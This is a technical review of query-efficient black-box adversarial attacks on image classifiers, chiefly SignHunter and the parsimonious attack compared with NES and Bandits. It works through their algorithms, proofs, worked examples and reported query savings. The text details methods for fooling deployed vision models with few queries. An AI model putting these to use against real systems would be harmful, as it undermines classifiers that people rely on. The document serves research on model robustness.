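To use a search method designed for a Hamming oracle, the attacker would have to convert loss values into distances. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly start from an exact formula. Let h be the Hamming distance between q and q*, and let a and b be the average sizes of the gradient entries whose signs are right and wrong in q. Then

$$q^{\top}g=(n-h)\,a-h\,b=na-(a+b)\,h .$$

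They call this an affine transformation of the Hamming distance, meaning a constant plus a multiple of h, but that is true only if a and b stay the same from one guess to the next. If every gradient entry has the same size c, both averages equal c, and the attacker can calculate the distance exactly as h = (n − q·g/c)/2. Otherwise a and b change with every guess, because they depend on which signs are wrong.

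Unequal sizes would help an attacker who knew them. If the gradient's entries had sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a single exact directional derivative would reveal all the signs, because no two sets of these numbers have the same sum. But the attacker knows neither the sizes nor which pixel value each belongs to.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly propose estimating the two averages from a sample of positions. For each sampled position i, the attacker takes two codes that differ only there. Half the difference between their directional derivatives is the size of gᵢ, and the code with the larger derivative has the right sign at i. The attacker then averages the sizes separately for the sampled positions where q is right and those where it is wrong, and substitutes the results for a and b in the formula. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call the resulting estimate of h a noisy Hamming oracle.

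The estimate works well only if the gradient's entries have similar sizes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly plotted the sizes for 1,000 images from each dataset, both at the original images and at random points in the box, and found them "fairly concentrated", with exceptions. For one MNIST image, the sizes lie between 0 and 0.002. Sizes within that range can still differ widely, and an entry of 0.002 affects the directional derivative as much as twenty entries of 0.0001.

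The size of this effect can be calculated if the gradient's entries are normally distributed. Suppose the attacker even knows their average magnitude exactly and uses it for both a and b. At Inception v3's resolution, a random guess's distance from the hidden code has a standard deviation of about 259, and the error in his estimate of that distance has a standard deviation of about 196. An exact distance would give him about 10 bits of information, but the estimate gives less than one bit about the distance. He therefore loses almost all the advantage of a Hamming oracle, which is that each answer resolves as much uncertainty as learning many signs.

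### Maurer's search with a noisy distance

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested the noisy oracle on artificial linear functions of 5 and 10 inputs, sampling a quarter of the positions. The estimated distance was exact when all gradient entries had the same size, but the error reached half the length of the code when the entries had several different sizes.

They then gave the estimates to an existing search method. Maurer (2009), in *A Search Strategy Using a Hamming-Distance Oracle*, describes an algorithm for guessing a hidden binary string of known length from its distances to the guesses. The test used a code of 80 signs, all of them plus, and measured 20 entries first. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran it 30 times with a new sample each time:

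| Different sizes among the gradient entries | Queries | Wrong signs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22, of which 21 for the sample | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | 4 |

The perfect result probably depended largely on the choice of code. After the sample, 60 signs remained unknown, and one more answer can't distinguish 2⁶⁰ possibilities. Maurer's search could finish so quickly only because it happened to try the hidden code early, and a code of all plus signs is an obvious one to try.

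Four wrong signs out of 80 would hardly harm an attack, given how many mistakes noisy FGSM tolerates. The number of queries is the bigger problem. Flipping one sign at a time recovers all 80 signs exactly with 81 loss queries, whatever the sizes of the entries, so the search used 30 fewer queries but couldn't guarantee that every sign was right. At the same ratio of queries to signs, recovering a code for Inception v3 would take about 171,000 queries. The entries of real gradients also have far more than two different sizes.

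In another test, on a quadratic function with seven inputs, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly added a method they call Elimination, which discards every code whose distance from the latest guess differs from the oracle's answer. Both methods found the hidden code in at most seven queries when the distances were exact, but needed more than seven and returned imperfect codes when the distances were estimated. Maurer's search ended three signs away on average, barely better than the 3.5 expected from random guessing. Elimination is especially fragile because a single wrong answer can permanently discard the true code. It also has to consider all 2ⁿ codes, which rules it out for images.

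### Searching along a Gray code

The attacker can avoid the conversion by maximising the directional derivative itself. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's method for this, Gray-code optimistic optimisation (GOO), adapts a general search algorithm that Munos published in 2011. A Gray code orders all 2ⁿ sign vectors so that neighbours differ in exactly one sign. For two signs, one such order is −−, −+, ++, +−. Moving one place along the order changes the directional derivative by at most twice the size of the largest gradient entry, so sign vectors close to q* in this order have directional derivatives close to the maximum.

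GOO divides the ordered list into intervals and measures the directional derivative along the code in the middle of each. It sweeps repeatedly through the intervals, from the largest to the smallest. At each size it picks the undivided interval whose middle code scores highest, and splits it in two if that score is at least as high as the scores of all the intervals already split in that sweep. This follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. A large interval may contain codes much better than its middle one, so the search keeps returning to large intervals.

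GOO comes with a theorem that bounds the gap between the best code found after a given number of splits and the best possible code, and the bound shrinks as the intervals do. The attacker doesn't need to know how quickly the directional derivative changes along the order. GOO also doesn't need to estimate a Hamming distance, so unequal gradient sizes don't cause the errors they cause in Maurer's search.

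But the theorem does not make GOO fast. Each halving of an interval fixes about one more sign, so isolating a single code for Inception v3 takes about 268,000 halvings, in addition to the queries GOO uses on other intervals. The order also has no connection with the image, so the early halvings settle the signs of whichever pixel values come first in the list, even if these barely affect the loss.

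Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found GOO slow in practice. They attribute this to its global search over all 2ⁿ codes, when an attacker needs only a code good enough to change the label. GOO found the exact signs on the function with seven inputs, but their divide-and-conquer method, SignHunter, performed significantly better and needed only 14 queries.

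## SignHunter: flipping halves, quarters and ever smaller groups of signs

GOO is slow because it searches through an ordering of all 2ⁿ codes. SignHunter avoids this by using a simpler property of the directional derivative, which is a sum with one term for each sign:

$$q^{\top}g=\sum_i q_i\,g_i .$$

The best choice for one sign therefore does not depend on the others, a property Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call separability. Flipping one sign at a time already relies on this property. SignHunter flips large groups first and single signs last, so each early query tests thousands of signs together.

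The preprint's introduction lists separability last of three properties, after the link to the Hamming distance and the smoothness that GOO relies on. By the time of the 2020 paper, separability came first: MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Fast and efficient black-box testing for AI cybersecurity* refers to it as Property 1. The 2020 abstract by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly emphasises that each query builds on the one before, whereas other attacks keep drawing random directions. It does not mention the Hamming distance.

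### The steps in order

The attacker keeps a sign vector s, and each query submits the image x + εs for some version of it. One pass runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting vector, for example all plus, and measure the loss.
2. Flip every sign. Keep the flip if the loss does not fall, and undo it otherwise.
3. Do the same with the first half of the signs, then with the second half.
4. Do the same with each quarter, each eighth and so on, until every group is a single sign.

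The attack stops when the model gives a wrong label or the queries run out. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call the groups chunks. Flipping a chunk C changes the directional derivative by

$$-2\sum_{i\in C}s_i\,g_i ,$$

so the attacker keeps the flip when the wrong signs in the chunk carry at least as much weight as the right ones.

The preprint's pseudocode saves one query by skipping the measurement in step 1. It sets the best value so far to minus infinity, so the attacker keeps the first flip whatever it does to the loss. If all the signs start as plus, the first image he submits has every pixel value lowered, which is also where Moon and colleagues' attack begins.

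SignHunter flips chunks in the same order for every image, so at each step an attacker can send the queries for a batch of images together. Batching is harder with lazy greedy, because each image has its own heap and needs a different block measured next.

### Eight signs

Suppose the gradient is (2, 1, 1, 2, −1, −2, −2, 1) and the starting vector is all plus. The directional derivative starts at 2, and the best possible value is 12, the sum of the sizes of the entries. The pass goes like this:

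| Flip | Positions flipped | Directional derivative with the flip | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | −2 | Undo |
| 2 | 1–4 | −10 | Undo |
| 3 | 5–8 | 10 | Keep |
| 4–7 | Each pair in turn | 4, 4, 4, 8 | Undo all four |
| 8–14 | 1 to 7, one at a time | 6, 8, 8, 6, 8, 6, 6 | Undo all seven |
| 15 | 8 | 12 | Keep |

After three flips the attacker has 10 of the possible 12, with only the last sign wrong. He then needs another twelve flips to find that one error. (Under the pseudocode he keeps the first flip, at −2, and reaches 10 on the second. The rest of the pass is the same.)

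Flipping one sign at a time gives the opposite pattern. The first four signs are already right, so the derivative stays at 2 through the first four flips, then rises to 4, 8 and 12 with the next three. This method finishes in about half as many flips as SignHunter. SignHunter is therefore the better choice only when the attacker needs a good sign vector rather than the exact answer.

The value at the end of each level has a simple formula. Write s⁰ for the starting vector. If n is a power of two, the chunks nest exactly, and every flip made so far has either reversed a whole chunk of the current level or left it alone. When the attacker has tested every chunk at that level, the directional derivative is

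$$\sum_{\text{chunks } C}\Big|\sum_{i\in C}s^0_i\,g_i\Big| .$$

In the example this gives 2 for the whole vector, 6 + 4 = 10 for the halves, 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 for the quarters and 12 for single signs. For a linear objective, the result at each level depends only on the chunks of that level, so the earlier levels do not change the final answer. They raise the loss sooner but roughly double the length of the pass.

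How many queries SignHunter saves over flipping one sign at a time depends on where the wrong signs are. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give an ideal case, in which all the gradient entries have the same size and the starting vector is right in the first half and wrong in the second. SignHunter then recovers all n signs in four queries, whatever n is, while flipping one sign at a time takes n + 1. At the other extreme, suppose the entries are still equal in size but alternate between plus and minus, and the starting vector is all plus. Every chunk with an even number of signs then sums to zero, so the derivative stays at zero until the attacker reaches single signs.

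If the objective were exactly linear, about half of SignHunter's queries would also be redundant. The effect of flipping a chunk would be the sum of the effects of flipping its two halves, so an attacker who had measured the chunk and one half could calculate the other. In the example, the attacker would need nine loss values, as many as when flipping one sign at a time, and could still make the large flips first. SignHunter only compares losses and doesn't calculate effects this way. Measuring both halves is probably better on a real network, where the calculated effect could be wrong and each extra query is another chance to fool the model.

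### Matching FGSM after a full pass

At the last level the attacker flips each sign individually, and separability guarantees that the better of the two choices is the sign of the gradient entry. The attacker therefore ends the pass with the same sign vector as FGSM, without having seen the gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly state as a theorem that, after 2^⌈log₂ n + 1⌉ queries, SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM if finite differences approximate the directional derivative well enough.

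They usually summarise the number of queries as 2n. That is right when n is a power of two, but it can be well off otherwise. The pseudocode rounds the chunk length up to a whole number and always schedules 2ʰ chunks at level h, so some chunks lie beyond the end of the image and contain no signs. A careful programmer would skip them, because a flip of nothing wastes a query. For the three datasets in the experiments the counts are:

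| Dataset | 2n | Flips in the pseudocode | Flips that change at least one sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,568 | 2,047 | 1,608 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,144 | 8,191 | 6,655 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 536,406 | 1,048,575 | 607,212 |

An attacker with 10,000 queries can complete a pass on MNIST or CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the attacker completes the level with chunks of 66 values and about a fifth of the next. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply on ImageNet, and any success has to come from partial progress at the early levels.

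Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite results on CIFAR-10, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, as support for the theorem. FGSM failed on 32% of the images, while SignHunter failed on 21% and averaged 692 queries per success. The results show that the attack works well, but they are odd support for the theorem, because most of the successful attacks ended long before a full pass. Also, if finite differences ranked sign vectors as the gradient does, no sign vector could reach a higher loss than FGSM's. Some of SignHunter's extra successes probably come from curvature in the loss, or from the restarts that follow a completed pass.

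### A probe as long as the whole allowed change

The proviso about finite differences matters because SignHunter does not use a small probe. It estimates the directional derivative as

$$\frac{L(x+\epsilon s,\,y)-L(x,\,y)}{\epsilon},$$

with the probe length equal to ε, the full change that the attacker may make. Over this distance, much longer than the probes in NES, the loss may curve a good deal, and the result can be far from the slope at the original image.

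Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note in their proof that the estimate need not be accurate as long as it is "rank-preserving", meaning that the sign vector with the higher directional derivative also gives the higher loss. The attacker only compares one vector with another, so subtracting the original loss and dividing by ε don't affect which one he chooses.

A second-order approximation gives an idea of when the ranking fails. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the original image. When the attacker flips sign i alone, he keeps the choice that agrees in sign with

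$$g_i+\epsilon\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}\,s_j .$$

FGSM uses only the first term. The second comes from having moved all the other pixel values by ε. At Inception v3's resolution, it is the sum of 268,202 parts. Each may be tiny, but if they tend to have the same sign, their sum can outweigh gᵢ. SignHunter then chooses the sign that suits the current vertex rather than the sign of the gradient at the original image.

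The theorem's conclusion can fail in such a case. Take two pixels, both originally 0, with ε = 1. The true label has a logit of 3.5, and its two rivals have logits of 2(x₁ + x₂) and −1.5(x₁ + x₂):

| Signs | Directional derivative at the original | Loss | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.03 | 0.97 | Wrong |
| + − or − + | 0 | 0.06 | Right |
| − − | −0.03 | 0.47 | Right |

The gradient is positive for both pixels, so FGSM raises both and fools the model. If SignHunter starts from all plus and follows the pseudocode, it keeps the first flip unconditionally and moves to all minus. Flipping either pixel back lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.06, so SignHunter undoes both flips and finishes the pass with the model still predicting the right label. If the attacker had measured the starting vector first, as in the description in words, the first query would have succeeded. The pseudocode's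 shortcut can therefore make an attack fail unless the ranking holds.

On real images, the search has many more ways out of such a corner, so this failure should be rare. It also matters only for the comparison with FGSM. An attacker wants a high loss at an image he can submit, and the long probe measures the loss at such an image.

### Each query is a candidate

With a probe of length ε, every image that SignHunter submits during its first pass is a vertex of the L-infinity ball, so each query tests a finished adversarial image, unlike most NES queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out this difference and ask whether querying only vertices is enough in general, given that a pass visits only about 2n of the 2ⁿ vertices.

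This makes SignHunter a set search too, although its inventors started from the gradient. If S is the set of pixel values that receive plus ε, flipping a chunk adds some members to S and removes others, and the attacker keeps the result if the objective F(S) does not fall. Moon and colleagues' attack compares blocks in the same way. The main differences are the shape of the groups and the order of the flips. SignHunter goes through its chunks in a fixed order and tests each one once per level, instead of looking for the most valuable group first. It is close to the single pass that Moon and colleagues did not include in their comparisons.

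Even where the theorem's assumption fails, the loss of the kept image never falls during a pass after the first flip, because the attacker has measured the effect of every change he keeps. The final vector may still not be a local optimum, since later flips can make an early decision wrong and the pass does not recheck it.

The pseudocode could use its queries slightly better. It checks the label of the image the attacker has kept, but not of one he has just rejected. With more than two labels, a flip can lower the loss and still change the label, as in the earlier example of a rival at 52%. An attacker who reads the top label of every answer would catch these cases without extra queries.

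Setting the probe length to ε also means the attacker doesn't have to choose it, as he does with NES and Bandits, and he has no number to tune to the scale of the loss. He still chooses a starting vector and an order for the pixel values, and both affect which images he tries, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe SignHunter as free of hyperparameters.

### Restarting after a pass

If the model still gives the right label at the end of a pass, the attacker starts another pass from the image he has reached, with a new sign vector. To test each direction, he steps by ε from that image and projects the result back into the ball around the original image.

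These steps no longer lead only to vertices. Suppose the first pass left a pixel value at +ε. If the new vector has a plus there, the step would take the value to +2ε, and the projection returns it to +ε. If the new vector has a minus, the value moves back by ε to its original value, in the middle of the interval, since the opposite end is 2ε away. Every value in later passes is therefore at −ε, 0 or +ε, except for values near black or white.

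Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly may have seen an effect of this when they attacked the hardened model from a public MNIST challenge with 5,000 queries per image. The average loss of the candidate images dipped about every 2n queries, when a new pass begins. They conjecture that the dips occur because the candidates are no longer vertices. Doubling the step to 2ε would keep the search strictly on vertices, but they leave that for future work.

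The pseudocode suggests a second cause. Each new pass discards the sign vector that the attacker found in the previous one. If the signs start as all plus, the first flip of the new pass makes them all minus, and the attacker keeps this flip unconditionally. Every pixel value at +ε then returns to its original value, so roughly half of the changes disappear from the image. The loss should drop sharply at this point and recover as the pass continues.

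If this is the main cause, doubling the step would not remove the dips. It could make them deeper, because the first flip would then move those values to −ε. A vertex-bound version would also need to start each new pass from its current sign vector and loss. Testing the changes to the step and the starting vector separately could distinguish the two explanations.

Restarts can also help. On MNIST with a Euclidean limit, SignHunter's loss rises sharply after each pass. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compare this with the white-box setting, where PGD is stronger than FGSM. Restarting does not help in the two-pixel example, though. Once both pixels are lowered, moving either one back to its original value reduces the loss, so a second pass leaves the image unchanged.

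None of this affects ImageNet, where 10,000 queries end long before the first pass does. (A footnote in the preprint gives the reason as 2n being less than 10,000, but the main text correctly has 2n = 536,406.)

A small experiment outside image classification suggests a related limit. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used restarted SignHunter to minimise the squared distance to a random point in up to 100,000 dimensions, with a fixed step of 0.01, and compared it with NES and ZO-signSGD. With many dimensions and few iterations, SignHunter was much faster. It then stopped improving and began to oscillate, because every coordinate must move a full step each round.

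### Strips and squares

SignHunter's chunks are runs of consecutive entries in the list of pixel values, so their shape in the picture depends on how the software orders that list. A common order goes row by row and keeps each pixel's red, green and blue values together. Each row of an image at Inception v3's resolution then takes up 897 consecutive entries.

Successful attacks on ImageNet take 579 queries on average. By then, the attacker has finished the level with 256 chunks of 1,048 values and has started on chunks half that size. In the row-by-row order, a chunk of 1,048 values covers a little more than one row of pixels, so the pattern added to the image consists of thin horizontal strips across its full width, each raising or lowering all three colours together.

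The parsimonious attack starts with a similar number of groups, 192, but each is a square about 37 pixels wide in a single colour channel. Less of the gradient should cancel inside a square than in a full row, because two random pixels are about 19 pixels apart on average in the square and about 100 apart in the row. A row also combines the colours, which may cause further cancellation if the model responds to them in opposite ways. The squares should therefore raise the loss more for the same number of queries.

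Other software stores each colour as a separate plane. In that layout, a chunk of 1,048 values would be a strip of one colour about three and a half rows thick, which is more compact and doesn't tie the colours together. So two attackers who run the same algorithm on the same model could get different query counts because their libraries store images in a different order.

The algorithm works with any order, including one that lists the image square by square. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly raise, as an open question, the more ambitious possibility of using binary partition trees, which divide an image into regions according to its content. They also note that Bandits uses tiles to search a much smaller space, and they take this as a sign that SignHunter could need even fewer queries.

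### All plus or random

The pseudocode draws the starting vector at random from all 2ⁿ sign vectors, and a comment beside that line lists all plus ones as an example. These choices are very different because every image in the first pass is the starting pattern with some chunks reversed, so any fine detail in the starting vector stays in the image until the chunks are small enough to change it.

When SignHunter starts from all plus signs, the first two vertices it tries are a uniformly brighter picture and a uniformly darker one. It then tries pictures with one half brighter and the other darker, then flips quarters, and so on. If neighbouring gradient entries tend to share a sign, their sums over these chunks are large, so the loss rises early.

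A random start loses this advantage, because the formula for each level multiplies every gradient entry by the starting sign. With random signs the entries in a chunk cancel however smooth the gradient is. If all entries have the same size, chunks of k values achieve on average about 0.8/√k of the rise that FGSM would achieve:

| Chunk length on ImageNet | Flips to finish the level | Random start | All-plus start, if 60% of the entries in each chunk share a sign |
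|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048 | 511 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 66 | 8,191 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 100% | 100% |

The 60% figure is only an illustration, and unequal entries would raise the random start's share somewhat. But the gap is large enough to bear on the claim that SignHunter uses no prior knowledge about images. When it starts from all plus signs, the search favours patterns in which long runs of neighbouring values move together, which is a form of prior knowledge that a random start would not use. The MNIST attacks succeeded after about 12 queries on average, when the chunks were still at least 98 values long, which suggests that they started from all plus signs.

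Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly recognise the effect in an artificial test they used to tune the rival attacks, where the best image is uniformly grey. They attribute SignHunter's "superb performance" there to most gradient entries having the same sign. The experiment with the squared distance favours SignHunter in the same way. Every method started with all coordinates at 1, and the target's coordinates lay between 0 and 1, so every coordinate initially had to decrease. SignHunter could find this direction at once by flipping all the signs together.

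## The query savings reported against NES and Bandits

In 2019, the inventors of the parsimonious attack and SignHunter each compared their own attack with NES and Bandits. The 2020 abstract by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeats SignHunter's main figures. Both 2019 papers ran untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε at 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The parsimonious attack averaged 722 queries per success and SignHunter 579, while Bandits averaged a little over 1,000 in each paper. These are large savings, but each average covers a different set of images, and the two papers tuned the rival attacks differently.

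### Untargeted attacks on ImageNet

For the test at ε = 0.05, Moon and colleagues drew 10,000 random images that Inception v3 classified correctly. They also ran the comparison with two smaller boxes:

| ε | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean queries on images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
| 0.05 | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
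| 0.05 | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| 0.03 | Parsimonious | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 | 537 |
| 0.03 | Bandits | 91.3% | 1,382 | 520 | 774 |
| 0.03 | NES | 74.8% | 2,049 | 1,200 | 2,049 |
| 0.01 | Parsimonious | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 852 |
| 0.01 | Bandits | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,374 | 1,052 |
| 0.01 | NES | 48.2% | 3,598 | 3,000 | 3,598 |

White-box PGD fooled the network on at least 99.5% of images at every ε, so an adversarial image existed in nearly every case.

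At ε = 0.05, the parsimonious attack used 30% fewer queries on average than Bandits and 57% fewer than NES. As ε decreases, its lead over Bandits in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but its saving in mean queries falls from 30% to 18% and then 8%. Its median query count at ε = 0.05 is only 17% lower than that of Bandits, so much of the difference in the means comes from images that take many queries.

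In these tests, NES used 100 queries for each step and started from the original image. With steps of 0.01, it needs at least 500 queries to move any pixel value to the edge of a box with ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.01, where Moon and colleagues tuned the step size to 0.001, it needs at least 1,000. NES can succeed before it reaches the edge, but the parsimonious attack submits a vertex with its first query. Bandits takes a step after every two queries, so it is a stronger baseline than NES.

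### Averages over different images

A mean query count over successful attacks excludes the images on which an attack fails, which are usually the hardest. An attack that fools more images can therefore have a higher mean just because it includes hard images on which other attacks failed.

Suppose that on ImageNet, at ε = 0.05, the parsimonious attack and Bandits fooled every image that NES fooled. Then the parsimonious attack averaged 376 queries on those images and about 2,250 on the others it fooled, while Bandits averaged 603 and about 3,400. NES's mean includes none of these harder images.

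Moon and colleagues therefore also compare the attacks only on the images that NES fooled, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they introduced Bandits. On this measure, the parsimonious attack's saving over Bandits rises to 38% at ε = 0.05, 31% at 0.03 and 19% at 0.01. This comparison is fairer, but it excludes the harder images that NES, the weakest attack, failed to fool, which are more than half of the images at ε = 0.01.

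It also leaves open how to count an image on which NES succeeded and another attack failed. Ilyas and colleagues' results for VGG16, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, suggest that they included such failures in the average by assigning them a number of queries. Bandits averaged 594 queries over all its successes but 1,219 on the images where NES succeeded, although those images should have been easier than average. Counting about 7% of those images as failures at 10,000 queries each would account for the difference.

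### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Moon and colleagues used 1,000 images, assigned each a random target label and allowed 100,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 |
| NES | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 |
| Bandits | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 |

The parsimonious attack needed 54% fewer queries than NES. Both attacks succeeded on almost every image, so the choice of images barely affects this comparison. Still, two or three images on which only the parsimonious attack succeeded raised its mean query count from 7,371 to 7,485, so each must have taken tens of thousands of queries.

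Bandits did worse than NES on targeted attacks, although it had beaten NES in every untargeted test. Its inventors had published no targeted results, so Moon and colleagues had to find settings themselves. They tried 20 combinations of the learning rate and the image step, and kept the other three settings from the untargeted attack. A fuller search might have improved Bandits, so this result is weak evidence of how well it can do.

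The NES result is more reliable. The original NES paper reported a median of 11,550 queries, with a limit of a million instead of 100,000. Moon and colleagues' version needed about 10% more queries, and changing its momentum made little difference. The parsimonious attack's median is less than half of either NES median.

### A network trained to resist attacks

Moon and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had trained on adversarial examples. They used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, set ε at 8/255 and allowed 20,000 queries:

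| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean queries on images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 47.2% | – | – | – |

The parsimonious attack fooled the network on eight more images than PGD, which used the true gradient. Moon and colleagues call PGD an upper bound, but 20 steps of PGD can miss adversarial images in the L-infinity ball. More steps or several random starting points might have raised PGD's count above the parsimonious attack's. Still, the parsimonious attack used only the network's scores and succeeded about as often as a short white-box attack, while NES and Bandits succeeded much less often.

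### SignHunter on three datasets

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked undefended networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 1,000 images each and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their rivals were NES, Bandits and ZO-signSGD, which estimates a gradient from loss values and keeps only its signs. Each cell gives the failure rate, followed by the mean number of queries over successes:

| Attack (L-infinity limit) | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 12/255 | ImageNet, ε = 0.05 |
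|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 0%; 11 | 7%; 121 | 2%; 579 |
| Bandits | 68%; 328 | 95%; 432 | 7%; 1,010 |
| NES | 63%; 235 | 37%; 313 | 26%; 1,536 |
| ZO-signSGD | 63%; 157 | 37%; 161 | 23%; 1,055 |

SignHunter did best on every dataset by both measures. (The text gives its MNIST average as 12 queries, slightly more than the 11.06 in the results.)

They repeated the experiment with a limit on the Euclidean, or L2, length of the change:

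| Attack (L2 limit) | MNIST, length 3 | CIFAR-10, length 127 | ImageNet, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 4%; 1,064 | 21%; 692 | 23%; 1,986 |
| Bandits | 59%; 673 | 39%; 1,202 | 11%; 1,636 |
| NES | 63%; 361 | 67%; 497 | 42%; 1,394 |
| ZO-signSGD | 75%; 881 | 80%; 528 | 52%; 931 |

(The CIFAR-10 length uses pixel values from 0 to 255, and the others use values from 0 to 1.)

Mean query counts can be very misleading when they include only successful attacks. In the L2 results for MNIST, SignHunter has the highest mean of the four attacks, but it failed on only 4% of images, while each of the others failed on at least 59%.

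### Charging for failures

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly deal with this by charging each failure the whole budget. If an attack fails on a share r of the images and averages m queries on the rest, its mean over all images is

$$(1-r)\,m + 10{,}000\,r .$$

For ImageNet with the L-infinity limit, this gives:

| Attack | From successes | From failures | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 567 | 200 | 767 |
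| Bandits | 939 | 700 | 1,639 |
| ZO-signSGD | 812 | 2,300 | 3,112 |
| NES | 1,137 | 2,600 | 3,737 |

Bandits and ZO-signSGD have nearly the same mean query count over successful attacks, but ZO-signSGD uses almost twice as many queries once its failures are included. Because the published failure rates are whole percentages, rounding alone could change each total by nearly 50 queries.

The same calculation for Moon and colleagues' ImageNet test gives 861 queries for the parsimonious attack, 1,487 for Bandits and 3,303 for NES. By this measure, the parsimonious attack uses 42% fewer queries than Bandits, compared with 30% fewer by the plain means.

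Counting each failed attack as the full query budget reflects how many queries an attacker uses if he always continues until the budget runs out. But it makes the result depend on the budget, especially when most attacks fail. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network, counting each failure as 20,000 queries gives an average of about 11,000 for the parsimonious attack and 13,000 for Bandits, a saving of only 15%. The saving is 33% using the plain means and 53% using the means over images that NES fooled. All three figures describe the same attacks on the same images, so a reported saving means little unless the averaging method is also stated.

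### Equal changes under a Euclidean limit

SignHunter changes every pixel value by the same amount. That suits the L-infinity ball, which limits the change to each value separately. A Euclidean limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker does better by making larger changes to the values that affect the loss most.

The linear approximation shows how much equal changes can cost. With gradient g and a limit ε on the length, the best change is proportional to g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's length. A sign vector scaled to the same length moves each of the n values by ε/√n. Even with every sign right, it achieves only the fraction

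$$\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

of that rise. The fraction is 100% if all gradient entries have the same size and about 80% if they follow a bell curve centred on zero. If a tenth of the entries have equal size and the rest are zero, it is only 32%. Ilyas and colleagues found no marked concentration of this kind in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, so the true loss is probably moderate.

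Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give the same explanation with an example from MNIST. They say SignHunter has to change all 784 values by about 0.1, while NES could change a single pixel by 3. A pixel can't change by 3, because pixel values run only from 0 to 1, but an attacker could turn nine black pixels white within the same limit.

On ImageNet, an L2 limit of 5 allows SignHunter to change each value by 5/√268,203, or about 0.0097. Except at pixels near black or white, this attack is therefore almost the same as an L-infinity attack with ε at 0.01, which Moon and colleagues tested. The results are also similar. The parsimonious attack failed on 18.7% of images under that L-infinity limit and averaged 2,141 queries, while SignHunter failed on 23% under the L2 limit and averaged 1,986.

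Bandits, by contrast, failed on 27.6% of images when limited to the small box of half-width 0.0097, but on only 11% under the L2 limit. The L2 ball contains that box and much more, and Bandits can use the extra room by changing some pixels more than others. The two figures come from different papers, which used different settings for Bandits, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this freedom helps.

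SignHunter had the lowest failure rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit, even though it changes every pixel by the same magnitude. On ImageNet, Bandits was more efficient at success rates above about 35%, and SignHunter was more efficient below that.

### What the headline figures average

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that SignHunter is 3.8 times less prone to failure and uses 2.5 times fewer queries than the state-of-the-art attacks "combined". In the 2020 abstract, they clarify that the comparison is with "the best combination" of those attacks.

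Both figures can be reproduced by comparing SignHunter with a hypothetical rival that has the lowest failure rate and the lowest mean query count over successes in each of the six settings, even when these come from different attacks. The rival's failure rates add up to 216 percentage points, against 57 for SignHunter, which gives the factor of 3.8. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives totals of 23,979 for the rival and 9,488 for SignHunter, a factor of 2.5. This method favors the rivals, because choosing the best real attack in each setting would raise the second factor to about 2.7.

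About 90% of the imaginary rival's queries are counted for failed attacks, so the saving in queries mostly reflects the difference in failure rates. MNIST accounts for just over half of the rival's total queries, although it is the easiest of the three datasets.

The factors also change a great deal with the settings included:

| Settings | Rival's failures divided by SignHunter's | Rival's queries divided by SignHunter's |
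|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| L-infinity, all datasets | 12 | 7.4 |
| L-infinity, ImageNet only | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| L2, ImageNet only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On ImageNet, averaging over both limits reverses the result. Bandits fails on 9% of images on average, against 12.5% for SignHunter, and uses about 2,100 queries per image, against 2,300. For L-infinity attacks on large photographs, the relevant figure is the 2.1-fold saving over Bandits in the third row.

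### How well the rivals were tuned

Bandits' failure on 95% of CIFAR-10 images may have inflated the headline factor of 3.8, but only indirectly. The imaginary rival used in the calculation takes the lowest failure rate among the competing attacks, which was 37%, from NES and ZO-signSGD. If Bandits had worked properly, it might have set a lower rate. The factor would have dropped to 2.2 if some rival had matched SignHunter's failure rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit.

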